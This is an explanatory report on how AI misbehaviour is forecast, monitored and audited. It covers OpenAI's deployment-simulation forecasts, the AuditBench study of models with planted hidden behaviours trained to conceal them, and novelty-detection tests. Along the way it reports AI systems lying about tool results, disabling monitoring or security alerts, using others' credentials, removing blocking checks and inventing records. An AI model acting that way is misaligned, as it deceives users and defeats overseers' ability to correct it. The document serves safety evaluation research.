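Unlike a typical benchmark, a random sample of real conversations includes difficult cases about as often as they occur in actual use. It also contains fewer signs that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified real and simulated conversations as tests at similarly low rates.

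The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

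### Which forecasts were blind

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers produced those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards, by applying the method to old data.

On March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, categories and statistical tests in a public archive. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. The outcomes came from the second and third weeks after release, and nobody on the team looked at them until April 21. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but the team did some of the work behind them after release.

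The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. The first is that each kind of misbehavior will be as common as it was with the previous model. The second is based on Challenging Prompts, a regular OpenAI test of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. For each of the nine content categories the test covers, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their observed rates of misbehavior, and used it to turn GPT-5.4's score into a forecast.

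### What the forecasts got right

Across the three releases, 13 rates of misbehavior in the nine content categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the forecasts for the other 9 were made after the fact. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts are for extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the score could not show any difference between models. That is a weakness in a test, but without extremism the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. For GPT-5.4 alone, counting changes of any size, each method got 7 of the 9 directions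 right.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's published rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

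The registered tests checked whether the simulation was more accurate on average than each simpler forecast. The table shows the p-values, which are small when a result this good would be unlikely if the simulation had no real advantage. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
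| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected data | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last row differs from the second because the researchers found and corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had recorded as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favored their own method. Because of the timing of the corrections, they say that the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation. Neither advantage was significant in the only forecasts made before the release.

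The simulation was closer to the observed rate than the Challenging Prompts estimates in six of the nine categories. But those estimates came from a line fitted to only three earlier models, which is very few. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

The previous model's rates were a stronger baseline. The simulation came closer than they did to the rates after release in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that the larger changes matter most. But using the previous model's rates assumes no change, so this baseline is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those are.

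### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
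| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row. Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing a tool's results, became three times as common, and the forecast was almost exact. A forecast that repeated the old rate would have missed this increase.

The last row shows the method's worst failure. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

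Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

We can treat these forecasts as a safety metric by calling a forecast green if it is no higher than the previous model's observed rate. A false green is then a green forecast followed by a rise in the rate. The rate rose in 13 categories, and 5 of them had green forecasts (harassment, mental health, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), a false-green rate of 38 percent. Of the 7 categories in which the rate fell, only self-harm had a forecast above the old rate, a false-alarm rate of 14 percent. These percentages are very rough because there are only 20 categories, and a few of the changes were tiny. Still, the simulation forecast a rise in 8 of the 13 categories where the rate rose, while assuming no change would have forecast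 none.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on prefixes from its own real conversations, which they could do only after its release. If we call the resulting rate the replay rate, then

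forecast / observed = (forecast / replay) × (replay / observed).

The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. The second reflects how the simulated environment differs from the real one, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two effects can offset each other, for instance if one ratio is 2 and the other is 0.5.

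Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause is that the software that generated the simulated answers differed from the software behind the live product. Williams and colleagues have since fixed this difference.

This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the result measures the effect of changing conversations between two fairly similar models. The researchers warn that it isn't evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

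Some of the environment's bias was visible in the older model's results. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but its observed rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast up by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. However, the same correction would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse.

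More recent conversations might also improve the forecasts. The prefixes for GPT-5.4's forecast ended on January 31, more than a month before its release. The typical variation in a category's rate during one model's deployment was larger than the typical difference between successive models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new standing instructions to the model.

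### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's private data, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from 100,000 of these conversations.

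Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. That is useful to an auditor who has no better evidence, but it would be weak support for a decision to release a model.

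Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates estimated from WildChat and the observed rates. About 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. The estimates were least accurate in six categories closely tied to tool use or long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. One would expect this from a distribution shift, because WildChat contains mostly short chats from a time when few people used AI agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

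An outside auditor usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know how sure the model was.

Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool designed to provoke serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Models with more ordinary failures may also have more dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures.

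### Simulating agents

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

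To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The tasks were about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without the extra information, the simulated continuation passed as real 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. OpenAI forecast higher rates for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories.

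OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a later model. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 responses from GPT-6 Astra and 73 from the older GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI also cautions that internal tasks differ from what customers do.

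The monitor also judged misbehavior from the models' chains of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra's contain less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect less evidence in the chains of thought rather than less misbehavior. The simulation was also less convincing this time. Astra's simulated work passed as real in 42.6 percent of comparisons, and its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

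### When forecast and outcome are wrong together

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can't reveal an error that the graders make both times. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers per 100,000 and the grader catches 30 percent of them. The forecast and the observed rate will both be 30 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the grader misses 70 percent of the harm. False alarms also matter when misbehavior is this rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 adds 10 flags per 100,000 answers, which would be most of the flags in a category like non-violent wrongdoing.

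OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier reports, but in the misalignment categories they depend on the chain of thought. If a model's intentions stop appearing there, both the forecast and the observed rate will fall, even if the model's behavior stays the same. Occasional random audits by people, like the one that corrected the chatbot grader's estimate earlier, would independently check both numbers.

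A flagged answer is also only a proxy for harm. Calculator hacking misleads people about where a number came from, but the number may well be right. A grader can flag an answer that encourages emotional dependence, but the flag doesn't show whether the user became dependent. The study measures error as a ratio, so an estimate of half the true rate counts as the same error whether the behavior is a harmless oddity or help with suicide.

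The method misses most rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this works only if some old conversation can trigger the failure, and a new tool may create failures that no old conversation can trigger.

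The search for unknown kinds of misbehavior has a higher detection threshold. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. A behavior just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers. The conclusion also assumes that their audit notices anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for this is a retrospective finding that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That was an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behavior in the whole study.

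OpenAI has already used the method's results to guide changes to models and decisions about releases. If developers keep adjusting a model until its simulated rates look good, they may favor changes that help specifically on the sampled conversations or with the particular graders. The published record can't show how accurate the forecasts would be then. It also covers only models that OpenAI released, since an unreleased model has no outcome to compare with its forecast.

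### Fixed tests, monitoring and audits

In December 2026 OpenAI described three ways it measures alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. It regards all three as proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation.

Fixed tests work as regression tests, but they can't reveal problems nobody has thought to test for. They also become less reliable over time, because a newer model may detect that a setup is artificial when an older one did not.

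Monitoring real use can uncover failures that nobody would have thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. But monitoring finds only failures that the monitors recognize, in the tasks that people happen to assign. Models are also hard to compare because their users and tasks differ. And if a safeguard such as a filter stops an agent before it acts, the developer doesn't learn what the agent would have done.

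Deployment simulation lies between these two approaches because it uses real tasks but gives every model the same ones. This avoids the problem of changing tasks, but the environment is less realistic.

In adversarial audits, AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. OpenAI's audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user. An audit can find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's account, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in practice. So, as with red-teaming, an audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

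Anthropic also publishes work on simulated deployments, which it uses to find examples of failure. Its researchers think of situations where an agent's failure could do harm, run models through them with Petri, and review the transcripts by hand. They publish the most compelling failures as case studies. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts, these don't give a rate that anyone could check after release.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In this report's terms, the audits were a false green. Like the Texas City explosion, the incidents don't show how often false greens occur.

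## How can a test use a shift that the tested mechanism is not told about?

Waiting for incidents like these is a slow way to learn how often a metric or its checker fails. Testers can instead change the conditions on purpose and see whether the checker raises an alarm. The result means little if the checker's designers knew the change in advance, since they could have prepared for that change alone. Testers therefore need an *undisclosed shift*, a change they make without giving the checker or its designers a description of it.

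### Why a good test shift is hard to find

An undisclosed shift is useful only if it also makes the proxy diverge from the outcome and resembles something that could really happen. Each of these three requirements is easy to meet alone, but meeting one can make the others harder to meet. Suppose an outside team tests the hospital's pneumonia score, which relies on fever, by running it on altered patient records.

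The most likely changes are the ones the designers have already thought about, so if the testers simulate a hard winter, the designers have probably prepared for it. The testers can instead simulate a change nobody has considered, but they will struggle to argue that it could happen.

The testers also need to know how the score works to find a change that breaks it. Its designers know the most about this, but asking them would give them hints about the test. To confirm that the change breaks the score, the testers need real outcomes, which invented patients don't have. Records from another hospital would help, but only if the designers haven't already used them.

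Most realistic changes have little effect on the link between fever and pneumonia, so testers who pick changes at random will waste many of their tests. If they instead search for changes that break the link, they may find odd ones, such as a hospital where every pneumonia patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

A shift can also be too easy to detect. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built *NovPhy*, a test based on Angry Birds, a video game in which players launch birds at pigs. Each altered task needs a different solution from the normal one, so an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working to detect the change. They suggest measuring detection in separate trials where the old solution still works, but they didn't run any. Those trials would be closer to a false green, in which nothing visible goes wrong.

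### Searching for settings where the proxy fails

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) precisely define a shift that separates a proxy from the real goal. Their example is a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese".

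A level is a single setting, such as one maze layout. It is *non-distinguishing* if every behavior that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* by a margin *C* if some behavior that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible result on the true goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β after release. The danger is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

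The problem barely changes ordinary averages before release. If results range from 0 to 1 and one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, always going to the corner lowers a mouse's average result by at most 0.001.

An automated search can find the rare levels that matter by looking for high *regret*, which is the best possible result in a level minus the agent's actual result. The program generates levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret, makes small random edits to them and repeats. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this search to train agents, but testers could use the same levels as a test.

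In two of the three games, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the other game, the threshold was about 1 percent. In the corner maze, every version of the search prevented the error when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edited levels and knew the best possible result in each, prevented it in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

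The search needs a reliable measure of the true goal, which people lack when they rely on a proxy. The simulations can supply one because a programmer can look up where the cheese is, whereas a hospital can't look up who has pneumonia. Even in the simulations, a weaker version of the search lacked a reliable measure because it estimated the best possible result from the best one the agent had ever achieved. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well in distinguishing levels, so their estimated regret there was falsely low and the search passed over those levels. One such search did worse than random training in that game.

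The search also can't find a distinguishing level if the starting levels include none and the edits can't create one. People still have to decide what the program may vary, and those choices limit how surprising the resulting shifts can be.

### How designers learn about the test

Machine learning researchers who test models on shifts have often let information about the test reach the people who were supposed to work without it. For years, many tuned detectors of unfamiliar images on the same kinds of unfamiliar images they used in the final test. In 2018, Alireza Shafaei and colleagues proposed tuning on one collection of unfamiliar images and testing on a different one.

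A similar problem affected research on *domain generalization*, training a model on some kinds of data, such as photos and cartoons, so that it works on another, such as sketches. Researchers sometimes used data from the test domain to choose which version of a model to report. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of seven existing datasets with common rules for making that choice. According to *Spawrious* (2023), they found that ordinary training did about as well on average as the specialized methods when all were carefully tuned.

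The training data can also reveal the direction of a shift. In Colored MNIST, a program sorts handwritten digits into two groups. Color matches the correct group in 80 or 90 percent of the training images but in only 10 percent of the test images, so a program that relies on color gets most of the test wrong. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that standard methods scored at most 10.5 percent on the test images, compared with 50 percent for guessing and a best possible score of 75 percent.

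*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added another set of training images to this task. When color in the added set pointed the usual way, the worst result stayed far below the typical one. When it pointed the opposite way, almost as strongly as in the test, that one set removed most of the difficulty, and the worst result came close to the typical one. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies in theory how labeled samples from the target change the minimum amount of data a learner needs when an adversary chooses the test domains.

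Even if the test data stay secret, a detector can look skilled by chance when its designers can submit many versions and see their scores. Suppose a hidden set has 100 yes-or-no cases and every version guesses at random. On average, the best of 20 versions will get about 59 right, and the best of 1,000 will get about 66 right.

Testers may also choose a shift because they have already seen it cause a failure. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added tests aimed at the behaviors involved. One is a misconfigured hacking exercise that an agent can't solve without attacking targets it isn't allowed to attack. This works as a regression test, but Anthropic says finding the most worrying behaviors before release is still hard.

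Newer benchmarks have fixed only some of this. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still reports results on PACS, a public dataset of art, cartoons, photos and sketches, where ordinary training averaged 83.8 percent and nine specialized methods averaged between 81.1 and 87.3. Any designer can look at all four domains before starting work, and large models may also have seen similar images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, and found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It suggests that CLIP's high scores may partly come from data it had already seen, and proposes a harder test on a wider range of datasets.

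In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe language-model benchmarks, such as LiveBench, that keep drawing questions from recent sources. They also call for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and record the exact model version tested. New questions make memorized answers less useful, but they don't necessarily introduce a new kind of shift, because training on this month's mathematics questions can prepare a model for next month's.

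### Benchmarks that leave the misleading cue intact

A benchmark can keep its data secret and still fail to separate the proxy from the outcome. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on this problem. In one example, a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest tubes, because many patients in the training images already had one. Doctors insert these tubes as treatment, so the model could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

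A good test of such a model would include many collapsed lungs without tubes. Salaudeen and Koyejo call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model that uses every correlation in the training data, including the misleading ones, does well on it. They found that many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, another popular collection, are misspecified. A warning sign is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. That pattern should not hold if the shift lowers the accuracy of models that rely on a misleading cue.

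*Spawrious* gives the example of a satellite image dataset from WILDS. Label frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, which could mislead a model. But the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, and the regional pattern isn't reversed, so a model can pass the test while relying on the region.

When researchers reverse a cue, models often perform very badly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to medical data. When an extremely strong cue was reversed, an ordinary model did worse than chance, and specialized methods did only modestly better.

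Few benchmarks are realistic, test what happens when a cue stops working, and also keep the shift secret. Testing on newer satellite images is realistic, and a good result is useful to someone who expects only that kind of change, but it can't show what happens when a cue stops working. Colored MNIST tests this, but researchers in the field already know that color is the misleading cue.

### Monopoly with changed rules

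DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made one of the most thorough attempts to hide a shift from the designers. Its SAIL-ON program funded teams to build AI agents that could detect and adapt to unexpected changes, which it called novelties, while separate teams created those changes. One test game was Monopoly, in which players buy properties and charge each other rent until all but one are bankrupt.

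Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe GNOME, a simulator they built at the University of Southern California. The agent plays a series of games called a tournament. The first games follow the normal rules, and from some later game onward the simulator applies a changed rule. The agent's designers do not know what will change or when. The agent must keep playing without a break for retraining and signal when it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators took the changes from a private library of about 45 to 50.

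Some changes matter far more than others that look almost the same. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, normally form a color group, and a player must own both before building on either. If the simulator gives Boardwalk a new color of its own, its owner can build there immediately, but giving both properties the same new color changes nothing important. A detector that only compares the board with a stored picture would raise an alarm in both cases.

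In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an early evaluation of their agent. Class changes introduced new kinds of objects or actions, attribute changes altered values such as rents, and representation changes rearranged things such as the order of the properties. A detection counted only if the agent had not raised a false alarm earlier in the tournament. Before any change, the agent won 76 percent of its games against three simple opponents.

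| Kind of change | Evaluators' difficulty rating | Detected | Detected by the best rival | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% |
| | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| Representation | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% |
| | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% |
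| | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% |

The percentages probably come from about 20 to 30 tournaments per row, so small differences mean little. The detection rates also don't show which misses hurt the agent's performance. The agent missed about two thirds of the hard representation changes and still won more games than before. It detected the hard class changes more often, yet its share of wins fell from 76 to 29 percent. For a safety monitor, missing a hard class change would be much worse than missing a hard representation change.

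### From half the changes to nearly all

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a later agent from much the same research groups. This time the paper states that the agent's designers knew nothing about the changes and the evaluators knew nothing about how the agent worked. Keeping the evaluators blind matters because evaluators who know a detector's methods might, perhaps without meaning to, pick changes that suit it or are sure to defeat it.

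The evaluators used more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. The changes affected actions, interactions between players, or relations between things such as properties. Each type again had three levels of difficulty. The agent detected every change in eight of the nine categories and 80 percent of the hard relation changes, with no false alarms.

The agent predicts what should happen next under the rules it has and compares this with what does happen. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, something has changed, and the agent can try different fines until it finds that $23 fits.

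This method suits Monopoly unusually well. The rules fix the exact result of most moves, so a single contradiction proves that a rule has changed, and false alarms are easy to avoid. A loaded die is harder to detect because an agent has to watch many rolls. Most safety metrics are more like the die. For example, no rule determines exactly how many hospital patients with a normal temperature should turn out to have pneumonia.

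Thai and colleagues attribute the misses to the agent's own behavior. Some relation changes show up only when a player takes a particular action. For example, a new rule might require the owner of the complete green group to build on all its properties in the same move. Because that group is expensive to complete, the agent may never own it and so never encounter the rule. Better analysis of the moves it did see wouldn't reveal the rule, so the agent would have to try moves that make no sense as a way of winning, much as a company has to audit some of the chatbot answers that look fine.

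The perfect scores are also less certain than 600 tournaments might suggest, because the independent trials are the changes, not the tournaments. Each category had about seven changes if the evaluators spread them evenly. With no misses in seven changes, the 95 percent upper bound on the agent's miss rate in that category is 35 percent.

The two evaluations used different kinds of changes, so they can't show exactly how much the agents improved between 2021 and 2023.

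### What the teams could know in advance

The SAIL-ON teams weren't told the specific changes in advance, but they had a good deal of information about them. A working group developed the program's list of eight agreed categories of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Anyone could download an example generator. The evaluators also periodically released some of the changes they had used, explicitly to help teams do better on the rest.

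The agents reflect this knowledge. The early agent tracked rents, dice and similar values, and it was best at detecting changes in attributes, though these may also be the easiest to detect. The later agent kept separate records of actions, interactions and relations, the three categories in its evaluation. Its scores are good evidence that an agent can detect new examples of known kinds of change, but much weaker evidence that it can detect other kinds.

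Sharing the categories was still a reasonable decision. Without an agreed list, "novelty" could mean almost anything, and evaluators could always defeat an agent by turning Monopoly into another game. Designers of real systems also know roughly what kinds of change to expect. But evaluators need to keep at least one category off the shared list if they want to learn how agents handle unexpected kinds of change.

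Thai and colleagues' agent may have had another advantage. To save time in the outside evaluation, they replaced their slower reasoning program with Python code that used its access to the simulator. They don't say how much this helped.

The timing of the changes may also have given agents information. Kejriwal and Thomas say that the starting game varied only within a narrow range, and none of the three papers on Monopoly describes tournaments without a change. If every tournament has one, an agent could ignore the game, raise an alarm at the latest possible start, and score 100 percent with no false alarms. There is no sign that any team did this, and the program relied on good faith to prevent such tricks. Including tournaments without a change would have made the trick useless.

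### Audits of models with planted faults

Testers can apply the same idea to the people and programs that audit AI models. They train a model to misbehave, give it to an auditor without saying what the problem is, and count how often the auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country.

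The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on chats that demonstrated it and others on made-up documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess when questioned, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviors, two ways of planting and two methods of concealment gives 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behavior. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Each figure below is based on 16 audits of each model.

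| What the auditor could use | Behaviors found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many different pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the auditor missed 42 percent, despite knowing there was something to find and having ten guesses. These conditions are generous, since an auditor who listed ten common worries about AI without looking at the model might get some right. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

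Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the published averages seem to include those 12. To save time, they judged each tool during development by whether its output contained useful clues. This proxy partly failed because some tools produced good clues that the auditor ignored, lost among irrelevant material or misinterpreted. A company that tests its monitoring tools one at a time could likewise overestimate how well the whole system works.

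An audit's starting assumptions affect what it finds. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor recognized models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it recognized a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage and aren't meant to cover every kind of problem.

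### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

How Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior affected detection more than which tool the auditor used. They planted the same 14 behaviors through documents and through demonstrations. With the best tool, the auditor found 87 percent of the behaviors planted through documents under the milder concealment training and 83 percent under the stronger training. Its overall rate of 58 percent implies that it found only about 31 percent of those planted through demonstrations.

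A model trained on descriptions of its own behavior may be able to describe that behavior more easily, which would help an auditor who asks the right questions. A natural fault usually has no such description in the training data, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the misbehavior in its cybersecurity incidents. This suggests that natural faults may be closer to the demonstrations than to the descriptions, or different from both.

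Some natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones. Every AuditBench model was trained not to confess, for instance, whereas nobody trains an ordinary model to hide its flattery. A natural fault might also affect many kinds of answers and so leave more evidence. It therefore isn't clear whether 58 percent is too high or too low for real audits, and the large gap between the two methods of planting faults is a good reason not to quote it as an estimate for them.

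Real risk assessments lack even this kind of estimate. In October 2026 METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

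METR thought the conclusion that risk was low was probably right, but doubted that it would have changed if the risk had been higher. As models get more capable, the report could therefore keep the same conclusion after it has stopped being true. To test this directly, Anthropic could give its assessment team a model with an undisclosed problem, mixed in with normal ones, and see whether the team's conclusion changes. This would take a lot of resources and be open to all the usual doubts about planted faults, but it would give a rough estimate of how likely the assessment is to detect a problem, which is now unknown.

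### A design for an undisclosed test

Suppose a company uses an automatic grader to count harmful chatbot answers and a checker to detect when the grader becomes unreliable. The company could test the checker as follows.

1. The company and an outside team agree on families of shifts, such as new topics, new wording, new kinds of users and new tools. The outside team adds at least one family that it keeps to itself. It deposits the full list of shifts and the rules for scoring with a third party before the test begins.
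2. The outside team creates several different shifts in each family without learning how the checker works. Where possible, it bases them on changes that happened at other companies, which are realistic but may be new to this one.
3. People audit a random sample of answers under each shift. This shows whether the grader has really become unreliable or the shift is harmless. The team doesn't decide this by intuition, and it doesn't use the grader or the checker to settle it.
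4. The checker receives harmful shifts, harmless ones and stretches of ordinary data in random order, with random starting times. The harmless ones should look as dramatic as the harmful ones, like the two ways of recoloring Boardwalk.
5. The designers get one attempt and see no scores until it is over. If they change the checker afterwards, they need new shifts to test it again.

The results might look like this.

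| What the checker received | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts: new topics | 10 | 9 |
| Harmful shifts: new wording | 10 | 9 |
| Harmful shifts: new kinds of users | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful shifts: new tools | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless shifts | 20 | 6 |
| No shift | 20 | 1 |

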